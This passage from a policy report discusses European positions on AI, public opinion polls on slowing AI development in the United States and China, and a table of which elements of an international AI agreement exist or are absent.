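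European leaders are not asking for a halt. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction. When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November 2026, she talked about building seven large computing centres for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026). The EU could contribute its experience of writing and enforcing rules for frontier models to a treaty, and could help control the supply of chipmaking machines through the Netherlands, where the manufacturer ASML is based.

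### Would the public support a slowdown?

American polls have found large majorities in favor of caution on AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn. A combined 64% thought developers should either wait until such AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. People readily agree, though, that something should be safe before anyone builds it.

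In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said yes. Mentioning experts on only one side probably raised that figure, and six months is much shorter than the halt MIRI wants, which could last decades.

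None of these questions mentioned the drawbacks that would dominate a real debate, such as a later cure for cancer, Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or a pause that China might secretly break. The polls suggest that an American president could slow AI without offending most voters, but they are weaker evidence of how firmly voters would support a treaty after opponents had campaigned against it.

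Chinese opinion seems more favourable to AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. The statement was also about ordinary products, so someone could agree with it and still want to stop superintelligence. But the survey gives little sign of public pressure on Chinese leaders to slow down.

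### How much of an agreement exists?

So far the United States and China have made a promise about nuclear weapons, possibly made another about other military decisions, and agreed on a communication channel. These steps are parts of the first two stages of MIRI's plan, but limits on AI would take effect only in the fourth.

The table covers agreements between governments, except where noted. "Under discussion" means governments or companies have announced a plan or intention but have not put it into practice.

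| What an agreement needs | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A shared scientific account of the risks | In place | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | In place as a promise | The American and Chinese statements of November 2024 |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Under discussion | Bessent's account; China's does not mention it |
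| Warnings about serious incidents | Under discussion | An agreed channel, but no public definition of an incident |
| Common methods for testing models | Under discussion | A planned exchange of good practice |
| Outside auditors at frontier companies | Under discussion | A voluntary American deadline of 31 December |
| Binding safety rules for frontier models | In place in the EU only | The AI Act |
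| Advance notice of large training runs | Absent | |
| An international register of AI chips | Absent | |
| A limit on training, capability or AI-run research | Absent | |
| International inspections | Absent | |
| Agreed penalties for cheating | Absent | |
| Guaranteed benefits for countries that join | Absent | |
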